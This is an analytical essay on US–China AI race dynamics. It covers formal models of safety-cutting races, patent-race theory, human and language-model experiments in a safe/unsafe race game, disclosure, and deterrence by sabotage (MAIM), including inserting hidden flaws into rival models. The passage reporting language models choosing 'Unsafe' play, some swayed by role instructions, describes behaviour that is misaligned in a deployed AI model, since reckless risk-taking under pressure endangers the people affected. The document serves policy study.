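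US curbs may slow Chinese AI companies without making them less determined. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says he expects the gap to widen in the near term, but that Chinese companies may eventually be less vulnerable to such restrictions. Others credit earlier controls with forcing Chinese companies to become more efficient.

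The history of the bomb has similar cases. In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. Britain decided within months to build a bomb alone and tested it in 1952. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and withdrew the offer in June 1959. China carried on and code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. The refusals did not bring either government into the race, since both already wanted the bomb, but they did not persuade either to leave it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the best hope for chip controls is to leave a rival so far behind that it stops trying. Nothing Chinese companies have done since November suggests they are close to stopping.

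On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public and promises simpler licences for future open-source exports, so Chinese companies could probably keep giving away their best models. An American official could still take the draft as evidence that Beijing now thinks its AI too valuable to share.

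## What rivals know about each other's position and the risks they then take

American and Chinese officials have mostly public AI models to go on when they judge how far behind China is. In one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, better information about each other's position makes both sides less safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to its rivals, where e is their enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

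A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. This helps less as µ increases, because differences in capability matter more.

### Two teams that hate to lose

Suppose two teams are racing, with µ at 2 and e at 1. Because e is 1, defeat is as bad as disaster, and both are worth nothing to a team. Each team's expected payoff is therefore its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

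Suppose neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, here ε/2, and since winning is worth s, it gains sε/2. But it also loses ε/2, because its AI is less safe in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s is 1, so both teams take every precaution and the chance of disaster is zero. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

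Now let each team know its own capability but not its rival's. Suppose the rival, with capability y, sets its safety at y/2, which leaves it a score of y/2. A team with capability x and safety s beats it if y is less than 2(x − s). As y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of that is x − s, and the team can expect

$$s(x - s)$$

This is largest when s is x/2, so a team's best response to a rival that sets safety at half its capability is to do the same. The weaker a team is, the more risk it takes. The stronger team always wins, and its capability, the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2, averages 4/3. The winner's safety therefore averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

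If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Call it Δ. The weaker team can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is exactly Δ, the weaker team would have to go below zero, so it has no way to undercut. If the leader were any more careful, it would leave room for the weaker team to win. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ, up to a maximum of 1. A team that leads by 0.1 accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster, while one that leads by 1 or more accepts none. The probability density of the gap is (2 − Δ)/2, so the overall chance of disaster is

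$$\int_0^1 (1-\Delta)\,\frac{2-\Delta}{2}\,d\Delta = \frac{5}{12}$$

or about 42 per cent. The formulas give these figures for other values of µ:

| Capability range (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| **10** | 0% | 1% | 10% |

Public knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because two teams that can see they are nearly level will cut corners, even if both are excellent. When teams know only their own capability, only a weak team cuts corners, and it wins only if its rival is also weak. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls in proportion to 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ.

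Which level of information is safest also depends on enmity. With µ at 1 and enmity at one half, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both teams know both capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that sharing information can reduce the risk between rivals who do not much mind losing to each other. More competitors usually raise the risk. Five teams at full enmity, with µ at 2, face a 60 per cent chance of disaster even if none of them knows any team's capability, including its own.

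### When luck matters

The best performer always wins in that model, by however small a margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck in. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead improves the chance of winning. When m is zero, the rivals are equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, however small the lead, and the model reduces to the earlier one.

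Decisiveness has a strong effect on rivals who know they are level. At full enmity, trimming safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4, which is worth smε/4, and costs it ε/2. The two balance when s is 2/m, so the risk rises quickly with m:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | Chance of disaster between level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 55% | 0% |
| **4** | 60% | 50% |
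| **6** | 65% | 67% |
| **20** | 88% | 90% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues then average the risk over all the capabilities two states might have. Public knowledge now leads states that find they are far apart to compete less, but it also leads states that find they are close to cut corners on safety. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that.

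The crossover happens because close rivals respond so strongly to luck. They have little reason to cut corners once doing so adds little to their chance of winning, so they quickly become careful as m falls. A weak state that knows only its own capability becomes careful more slowly, and it sometimes wins by luck while still taking risks.

The number 6 is not a general threshold. At the same values of µ and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49 per cent with either kind of knowledge. In a race without luck, public knowledge would be clearly worse if capabilities ranged more widely. In every case that Emery-Xu and colleagues consider, states that do not know even their own capability are at most as dangerous as states that do.

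Sputnik is their example of a state discovering that a rival is close. After the launch, Eisenhower gave priority to the delayed American satellite project, and the first American satellite was in orbit within four months. From 1964 to 1966, the United States spent more than 4 per cent of its federal budget on NASA. This is good evidence that a visible rival speeds up a race, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the race becomes, since a failed rocket threatens few people. The missile gap doesn't fit either model well, because the Americans were wrong about the Soviet position rather than ignorant of it.

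In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's tests to go wrong too, each state takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum, and no state knows its own or its rivals' capability, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless it was already certain to be fully careful.

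### When a laggard gives up

Every player in these models has to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a better model would let states stay out, as most have with nuclear weapons.

The omission matters because a team that knows it is behind may have nothing to race for. In the public case of the 2013 model, a laggard at full enmity gets zero whatever it does, so any cost would be a reason to leave. But if it left, the leader would take full precautions. A laggard less than 1 behind could then return, cut corners and win, and only a wider gap would keep it out.

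In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues considered two firms in a patent race that would be profitable for one of them but not for both. They found that if the firm that is behind can never become the favourite, it drops out at the start, however small the other firm's lead.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and finishing the race costs each firm 60. A firm racing alone would make 40. If two firms compete and the leader has a 55 per cent chance of winning, both expect to lose money at the start. After each has spent 10, only 50 remains to be paid, so the leader expects to gain 5 by continuing and the follower expects to lose 5. The follower would quit at that point. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to begin.

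The follower stays in the race if it has some hope of leapfrogging the leader. It may have that hope when research has several stages, because it could get lucky and finish an early stage first. It may also have it when firms learn of each other's efforts only after a delay, because it could catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to nothing, even a tiny lead drives the follower out. In this respect, secrecy about position leads more firms to enter the race and stay in it.

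Harris and Vickers (1985) reached a similar result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. The eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it, if at all, only in the first stage. Their later model, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), adds luck. In that model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. People behaved in much the same way in Kassab and Xie's (2025) laboratory patent race, where they could see each other's progress. Participants invested most when tied, less when ahead and least when behind.

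Belief in a decisive advantage weakens the deterrent effect of a lead. Fudenberg and his co-authors point out that a small lead deters nobody if racing would be profitable for both firms. In the example, suppose the firms come to see a 1 per cent chance that the prize is worth 10,000 rather than 100. Its expected value rises from 100 to 199. The follower's 45 per cent chance of winning is then worth about 90, which exceeds the cost of 60, so it stays in although it knows it is behind. A state has a further reason to stay in a race for AGI, because it may have to live under the winner if it drops out, while a firm that abandons a patent race loses nothing more.

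### People racing in an experiment

The patent studies measure effort, but an AI company that falls behind might try to catch up by taking risks rather than by working harder. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited volunteers online and had them play in pairs, each as a company in a technology race.

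In each round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe a step and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival it paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1, while against an Unsafe rival it paid 2 and Safe paid 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

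Only the winner, or both players after a tie, risked losing their earnings from the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing them all, depending on their group, and one who had chosen it half the time ran half that risk. The players saw each other's choice and progress after every round, so the experiment corresponds to the case of public knowledge.

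The analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, from the second round onward. On average, people chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time. Both predictions the two researchers registered in advance failed. People facing a 90 per cent maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a player's general taste for gambling did not predict their choices.

A search for other patterns showed that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

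The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in one version of the analysis. Without an adjustment for the player's opening move, p rises to 0.113. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, it is 0.064, and the tendency to copy also narrowly misses significance. Simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect in every situation, show a slight effect in the opposite direction. That may be because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so the players in front include many who like to choose it.

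Even a firmer result would have to be applied to AI with care. The players risked only a few pounds each, and one player's setback hurt nobody else, whereas a disaster in the formal models ruins everyone. Players also could not leave the race. All of them could see their rival's position, so the experiment did not test whether hiding it would have made them play more safely.

### The same race with language models

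A group that includes both researchers has since had seven language models play the same game in pairs, with 60 player records for each model (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human rate at 54 per cent, but its sequences of moves did not resemble those of people.

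The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did, and the same was true of Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it was the gap between the players. In races of three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, as the human study would suggest, but only until the researchers told it to play a risk-taker:

| Instruction to GPT-5-nano | Unsafe when leading | Unsafe in the middle | Unsafe when last |
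|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| **Most cautious roles** | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| **Most risk-taking roles** | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal in the bottom row occurs because Unsafe choices add steps, which puts the riskier players in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position.

It is also unclear how well the models kept track of the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the new state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The published test does not cover the seven models whose play the study compares. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that falling behind generally makes a competitor reckless. The study does show how much a few words of instruction can change the risks an AI player takes. Moving from the most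 cautious role to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies see much less of each other's progress than these players did. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but did not plan to release it for months. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes this as increasingly normal. Fudenberg and Koh found that hiding capabilities this way makes it harder for firms to slow down together.

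The effect of secrecy on risk depends on how close the companies are. If two American laboratories are almost level, secrecy may reduce the risk somewhat, because neither can see that a small cut in testing would put it ahead. But if one company has a long lead, secrecy hides that lead from rivals who might stop if they knew about it. A Chinese company that compares itself with public American models, for example, sees a gap of several months, which it can reasonably hope to close, but the true gap may be wider.

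Showing Chinese companies the true gap would probably not make many of them quit, because they can earn money as followers and can leapfrog by copying. Disclosure would have more effect on a company that was spending heavily only to be first. If the gap turned out to be just narrow enough, disclosure could also tempt a desperate rival to gamble, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Companies also choose what to reveal, which both formal models leave out. A company with a large lead might show it to discourage competitors, while one barely ahead would do better to keep quiet. Rivals could then take silence as a sign that the lead is small. They might be mistaken, because a company can also withhold a model to prevent copying or because it is not yet safe to release. Showing a capability does not always discourage rivals either. The first American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, for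 example, did not stop either side from building more.

Emery-Xu and colleagues favour letting states see each other's capabilities early in a race, when progress depends on luck, so that those far behind do not take pointless safety risks. They think secrecy is safer near the end, when extra effort reliably produces progress. Developers can now predict fairly well how additional computing power will improve their systems, which suggests that decisiveness, the degree to which effort determines progress, has risen since 2013. But nobody has measured it, and competitors act on what they believe it to be. A company convinced that a month's lead will settle everything has the same reason to skip tests whether or not it is right.

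### Whether a fast, visible race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, takes nearly the opposite view of the final stage. In her chapter for the 2025 volume that she wrote with Brundage and others, she argues that the main danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She therefore favors moving through it quickly, as long as the main players can watch each other's progress.

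She also expects AGI to help governments avoid starting a war by accident. For example, a government could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade. This benefit depends on both sides trusting the forecasts, and she accepts that flawed forecasts could make a crisis worse.

Kreps worries that a misjudgement will start a war, while the formal modellers worry that a competitor will rush out an unsafe AI. Knowing exactly where a rival stands could make the war less likely and the hasty release more likely. If the two sides are close and small leads are decisive, the fast, visible race she favours has the features that are most dangerous in the models. If they are far apart, or luck still matters a great deal, the models support her case for visibility but not for speed.

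Her case also depends on the assumption that governments and leading companies can observe test results, the scale of training runs and similar signs, and she suggests tracking computing power and energy use to confirm them. But she concedes that a state may lose by disclosing while its rival conceals. Faster development makes this problem worse if it makes every secret more valuable. She expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. The period of ambiguity now looks much shorter, but development has not become noticeably more transparent, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

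Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger. He points out that outside testers used to have months to test some new models, but by 2025 often had only days or weeks. He thinks better testing methods explain only part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if other developers did.

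Under such a policy, a company's caution depends on what it sees its rivals doing, much as it did for the volunteers who copied each other's last move. Players were also more likely to choose Safe when their rivals had done so. A company that wants to calm its competitors might therefore do better to let them verify how carefully it tests its models than to show them how capable those models are.

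## Attack, sabotage and attempts to lower the stakes

A company losing an AI race can work harder, take more risks or give up, but a state can also attack the leader. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, considers it the path to war most closely tied to an AGI race. The attacker could target data centres, chip factories, power lines, the models or the people who build them. Its methods could range from a barely noticeable cyberattack to assassination or missiles.

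### Why a losing state might attack

The belief that draws a state into a race can also lead it to attack. A state should enter if p × d × (W + L) exceeds its costs, where p is the chance that the winner gains decisive advantage and d is how much entering improves the state's own chance of winning. For a state that is far behind, d may be close to zero, so racing gains it little however much it fears defeat. But it may still be able to stop its rival. Let a be the amount by which an attack would lower the rival's chance of winning, and r the risk that the attack starts a ruinous war, which would cost K. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, the state should attack if

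$$p \times a \times L > r \times K$$

W has gone, because this state no longer hopes to win. With L at 60 and K at 100, some invented attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | Cut in the rival's chance of winning | Risk of a ruinous war | Smallest p that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covert cyberattack** | 5 points | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| **Sabotage of data centres** | 20 points | 2% | 17% |
| **Missile strikes** | 50 points | 20% | 67% |

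The attacker acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. This is Mueller's distinction between strategic reality and perception. James Fearon may be right that no AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, but a government that doubts him could still attack a rival to stop it from building one. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

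A motive to attack leads to an attack only if deterrence also fails. In 1963 President Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb the next year. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons at the time. The United States and China both have them now, which makes K much larger. The Iraqi case also suggests that an attack can make its victim more determined to race.

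Evidence about AI itself comes mostly from games and theory. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. The players risked nothing, so the game shows only that people in that position think of attacking. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that affect the risk of such an attack. The newsletter Import AI sums up a later version of their work by saying that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". The newsletter concludes that explaining to leaders how much AI could change the world might also make them more willing to attack.

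### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent such attacks into three approaches.

A state can protect its AI industry by hiding it, hardening it, defending it or building spare capacity. This lowers a in the condition for attack. The rival need not trust anyone's promises, because the defences are already in place. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and the attacker can then target whichever weak point remains. Protection also deters a rival only if attacking has some downside. A rival might as well try a cyberattack with almost no downside, even if it will probably fail.

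The second approach is to threaten retaliation, which raises the attacker's expected loss, r × K. The threat is believable for large attacks, because a country could hardly bomb American data centres anonymously, and America already has the nuclear and conventional forces to retaliate. It is much weaker against an attack that the victim might never trace. A threat to retaliate in kind may also fail to deter, because a state that is losing the race might sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's more advanced one. The victim would then have to threaten targets other than AI, and the attacker might doubt that the victim would escalate that far.

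Reassurance makes not attacking more attractive. Mueller's example of a country that lacked it is Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative seemed worse to them. The United States could offer joint research or let outsiders inspect its projects, which might lower China's estimate of L. It could even leave its data centres exposed to attack, so that China could punish it for breaking its word. Mueller doubts that words alone would achieve much, because a country's reputation changes slowly and foreigners notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves.

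These approaches partly conflict, because a state can't make its data centres both safe from attack and vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. Mueller favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others, such as better ways to identify who carried out an attack.

He also advises whoever is leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI. This is the most direct way to lower p, which would weaken the case for both racing and attacking. But the American government is heard less on this subject than companies that want to attract investment. A rival would also have reason to distrust the government's assurances, since a country about to gain a decisive advantage would want everyone to think it wasn't. The missile gap is only a modestly encouraging precedent, because the Americans went on building missiles after satellite photographs had disproved it.

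### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then at Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race for dominance. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it, and that if every country expected this, none would dare to build one. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

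The threat lowers d for the leading country, because a project that rivals may wreck is less likely to win, and adds a risk of war to r. In the first worked example, the threshold for entering was 1.7 per cent. If rivals would wreck half of all such projects, d falls from 30 points to 15. If entering also adds one percentage point to the risk of a war that would do harm valued at 100, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

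Delaney's version of the argument starts with a 70 per cent chance that China expects disempowerment. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, the three figures give about 25 per cent. The possible attacks he lists range from hacking and hiring criminals to cut cables, through assassination and missiles, to nuclear explosions high above America that would burn out electronics. He thinks the earlier ones are much more likely.

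The RAND political scientist Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Each would have to hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland, and he thinks neither could do that without nuclear weapons. Delaney answers that advanced computing is still concentrated in a few places, and that China might insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the Pentagon afraid to use them.

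A harder problem is knowing when to act. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar objection. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Delaney replies that vague threats can work too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A country could also start with small attacks and gradually show where its limits are.

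His reply works better for aircraft, which show up on radar, than for research inside a company. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only roughly estimate the company's acceleration. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and that judgement might lead to war.

Mazarr also argues that the proposal reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The Cold War superpowers avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would stand ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might be able to block the attack, so the threat could encourage countries to rush to build it in secret. The threat could also raise p. If Beijing announced that it would fight to stop an American superintelligence, officials in Washington who had doubted that superintelligence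 was important might reconsider.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommended, so the practical task is to make those threats stabilising. This is a good argument for hotlines and agreed limits, but a weaker one for making sabotage the basis of policy. Washington also might not believe a threat from China, which Delaney notes has issued many "final warnings" without following them up.

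### When sabotage deters nobody

Deterrence works only if a country can avoid attack by behaving well. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country cannot do this. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each country would grow by 6 if left alone. Sabotage costs the country that carries it out 1 and its victim 3. Suppose each country values its own growth plus its lead over the other:

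| | Own growth | Rival's growth | Value to this country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither sabotages** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Only this country does** | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| **Both do** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Only the rival does** | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Each country scores higher by sabotaging the other, getting 7 instead of 6 if its rival refrains and 2 instead of 1 if its rival sabotages too. Both therefore sabotage and end up with 2, when they could have had 6 if both had refrained. They do this because of how much they value being ahead. If each point of lead were worth less than half a point of growth, neither would have a reason to sabotage the other. A stronger belief in decisive advantage makes a lead seem more valuable, so the belief can bring about this worse outcome even if it is false.

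A country gains no safety by holding back if it expects to be sabotaged either way. The argument made by Hendrycks and his co-authors depends on the opposite assumption, that China would not sabotage a cautious America. Root's model is theoretical and does not show which assumption is right.

### Making second place survivable

RAND's Rideout strategy, proposed by Frelinger and Mueller, is meant to lower L, the harm from losing the race. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to knock out and to develop ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is for the country to survive no matter who reaches AGI first and to keep its options open afterwards. According to an anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), they would also create an agency to develop countermeasures and an intelligence centre to watch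 for dangerous uses of AI abroad.

Suppose the strategy cut a country's L from 60 to 20 and left W at 40. In the worked example with one point of added disaster risk, the threshold for entering the race rises from 5 per cent to about 8. The thresholds for attacking rise much further. A covert cyberattack is worthwhile only if p exceeds 10 per cent, up from 3.3, and sabotage of data centres only if p exceeds 50 per cent. Missile strikes are never worthwhile. Resilience discourages attack more than racing because a state that can tolerate second place may still want to come first.

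The Cold War followed roughly this pattern. During the missile-gap scare, America's means of retaliation looked vulnerable. From 1960 the United States put missiles on submarines, and soon afterwards in hardened silos, which made a surprise attack much less promising. The superpowers never fought each other directly, but they kept adding warheads until the 1980s.

A country can lower its own L without needing anyone's trust, which is a great advantage over treaties and promises. But American resilience would not lower China's L. If China expected an American AGI to dominate it, it would be just as afraid, though it would have less hope of stopping the Americans by force. To become less afraid, China would have to build its own resilience or believe American reassurances.

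China might also misread the preparations. The anonymous critique suggests that Beijing could see hardened data centres as the first step towards a sprint for dominance. Mueller thinks such defences give a country little extra power to attack. But Delaney lists hardening data centres and spreading training over many sites among the things America should do if it prefers racing to a world of mutual sabotage, so the same hardening could serve either defence or a race. Supporters of deterrence by sabotage, by contrast, would want data centres isolated in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

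Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, deals with this by adding reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while watching each other closely and continuing to invest. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to suffice. His plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, giving everyone time to adapt. METR's evidence of faster progress makes that less certain, although it is not evidence of a single sudden leap. Someone who expects such a leap would not believe that resilience lowers L by much.

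Another difficulty is that spare capacity and extra security take money and engineers away from building better AI. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that where AI accidents are normal, even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive one. If this is right, a country has a selfish reason to prepare, but its rival would also have a reason to treat resilience as part of the race.

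### A pact between leader and laggard

Sharing the prize lowers both W and L, and pacing reduces what each side gains by speed. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) instead proposes that the leader pass its older discoveries to the laggard in return for the laggard staying out of the race. This raises the laggard's cost of entry, c, because it would forfeit those discoveries if it started racing. If entering would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points and cost 0.5, it should enter when p is above 5 per cent. If it would also forfeit knowledge worth 1, the threshold rises to 15 per cent.

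In their model, two states can do research in each round. A discovery brings ordinary benefits and has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also sometimes causes an accident that hurts both states. Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, both go back to competing.

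In one of their examples, research succeeds 40 per cent of the time and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Winning is then worth 1 in every later round and losing costs 4. On these assumptions, the laggard's chance of winning an open race works out as follows:

| Discoveries behind | Laggard's chance in a race | Laggard keeps the pact? | Leader keeps the pact? |
|---|---|---|---|
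| **1** | 35% | No | Yes |
| **2** | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| **3** | 17% | Yes | No |

Stafford and Trager describe a "Goldilocks effect" in which only a gap of two discoveries suits both the leader and the laggard. A laggard that is one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up, and once it is three behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to keep sharing. The effect does not apply when ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, because a laggard that is far enough behind stays out anyway, or when they bring a great deal, because then no gap suits both.

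The pact also works only when the stakes are high. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader always refuses because it has too little to fear. The Rideout strategy could therefore undermine the pact, because a leader that had made second place survivable would have less reason to offer the laggard a deal.

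The laggard has more reason to trust a leader that promises to keep sharing knowledge than one that promises money. If the leader pays cash and shares nothing, it pulls further ahead until the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and then it can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing. Stafford and Trager find that the pact can sometimes survive even if the leader cannot see the laggard's research, or the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. But nothing enforces the pact after the breakthrough. The laggard also has to accept that the leader will win, which is unlikely if it thinks defeat would end its independence.

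Their historical evidence is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including several that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty was not the only reason, since some of these countries also had nuclear-armed allies to protect them. Some studies find that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb. The comparison with AI is also imperfect because the leading countries already had the weapon and everyone knew what it could do.

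A similar pact for AI would face two problems that have grown since 2022. First, the United States has less to offer, because Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American models without promising anything in return. President Trump has also agreed to sell China older chips, which looks like the leader's side of such a pact, but he did not ask China to stay out of a race for AGI. Second, the Goldilocks effect requires each discovery to have only a small chance of being the breakthrough, so that the laggard can expect many years of shared knowledge. As AGI seems closer, the laggard can expect less shared knowledge and is more tempted to race.
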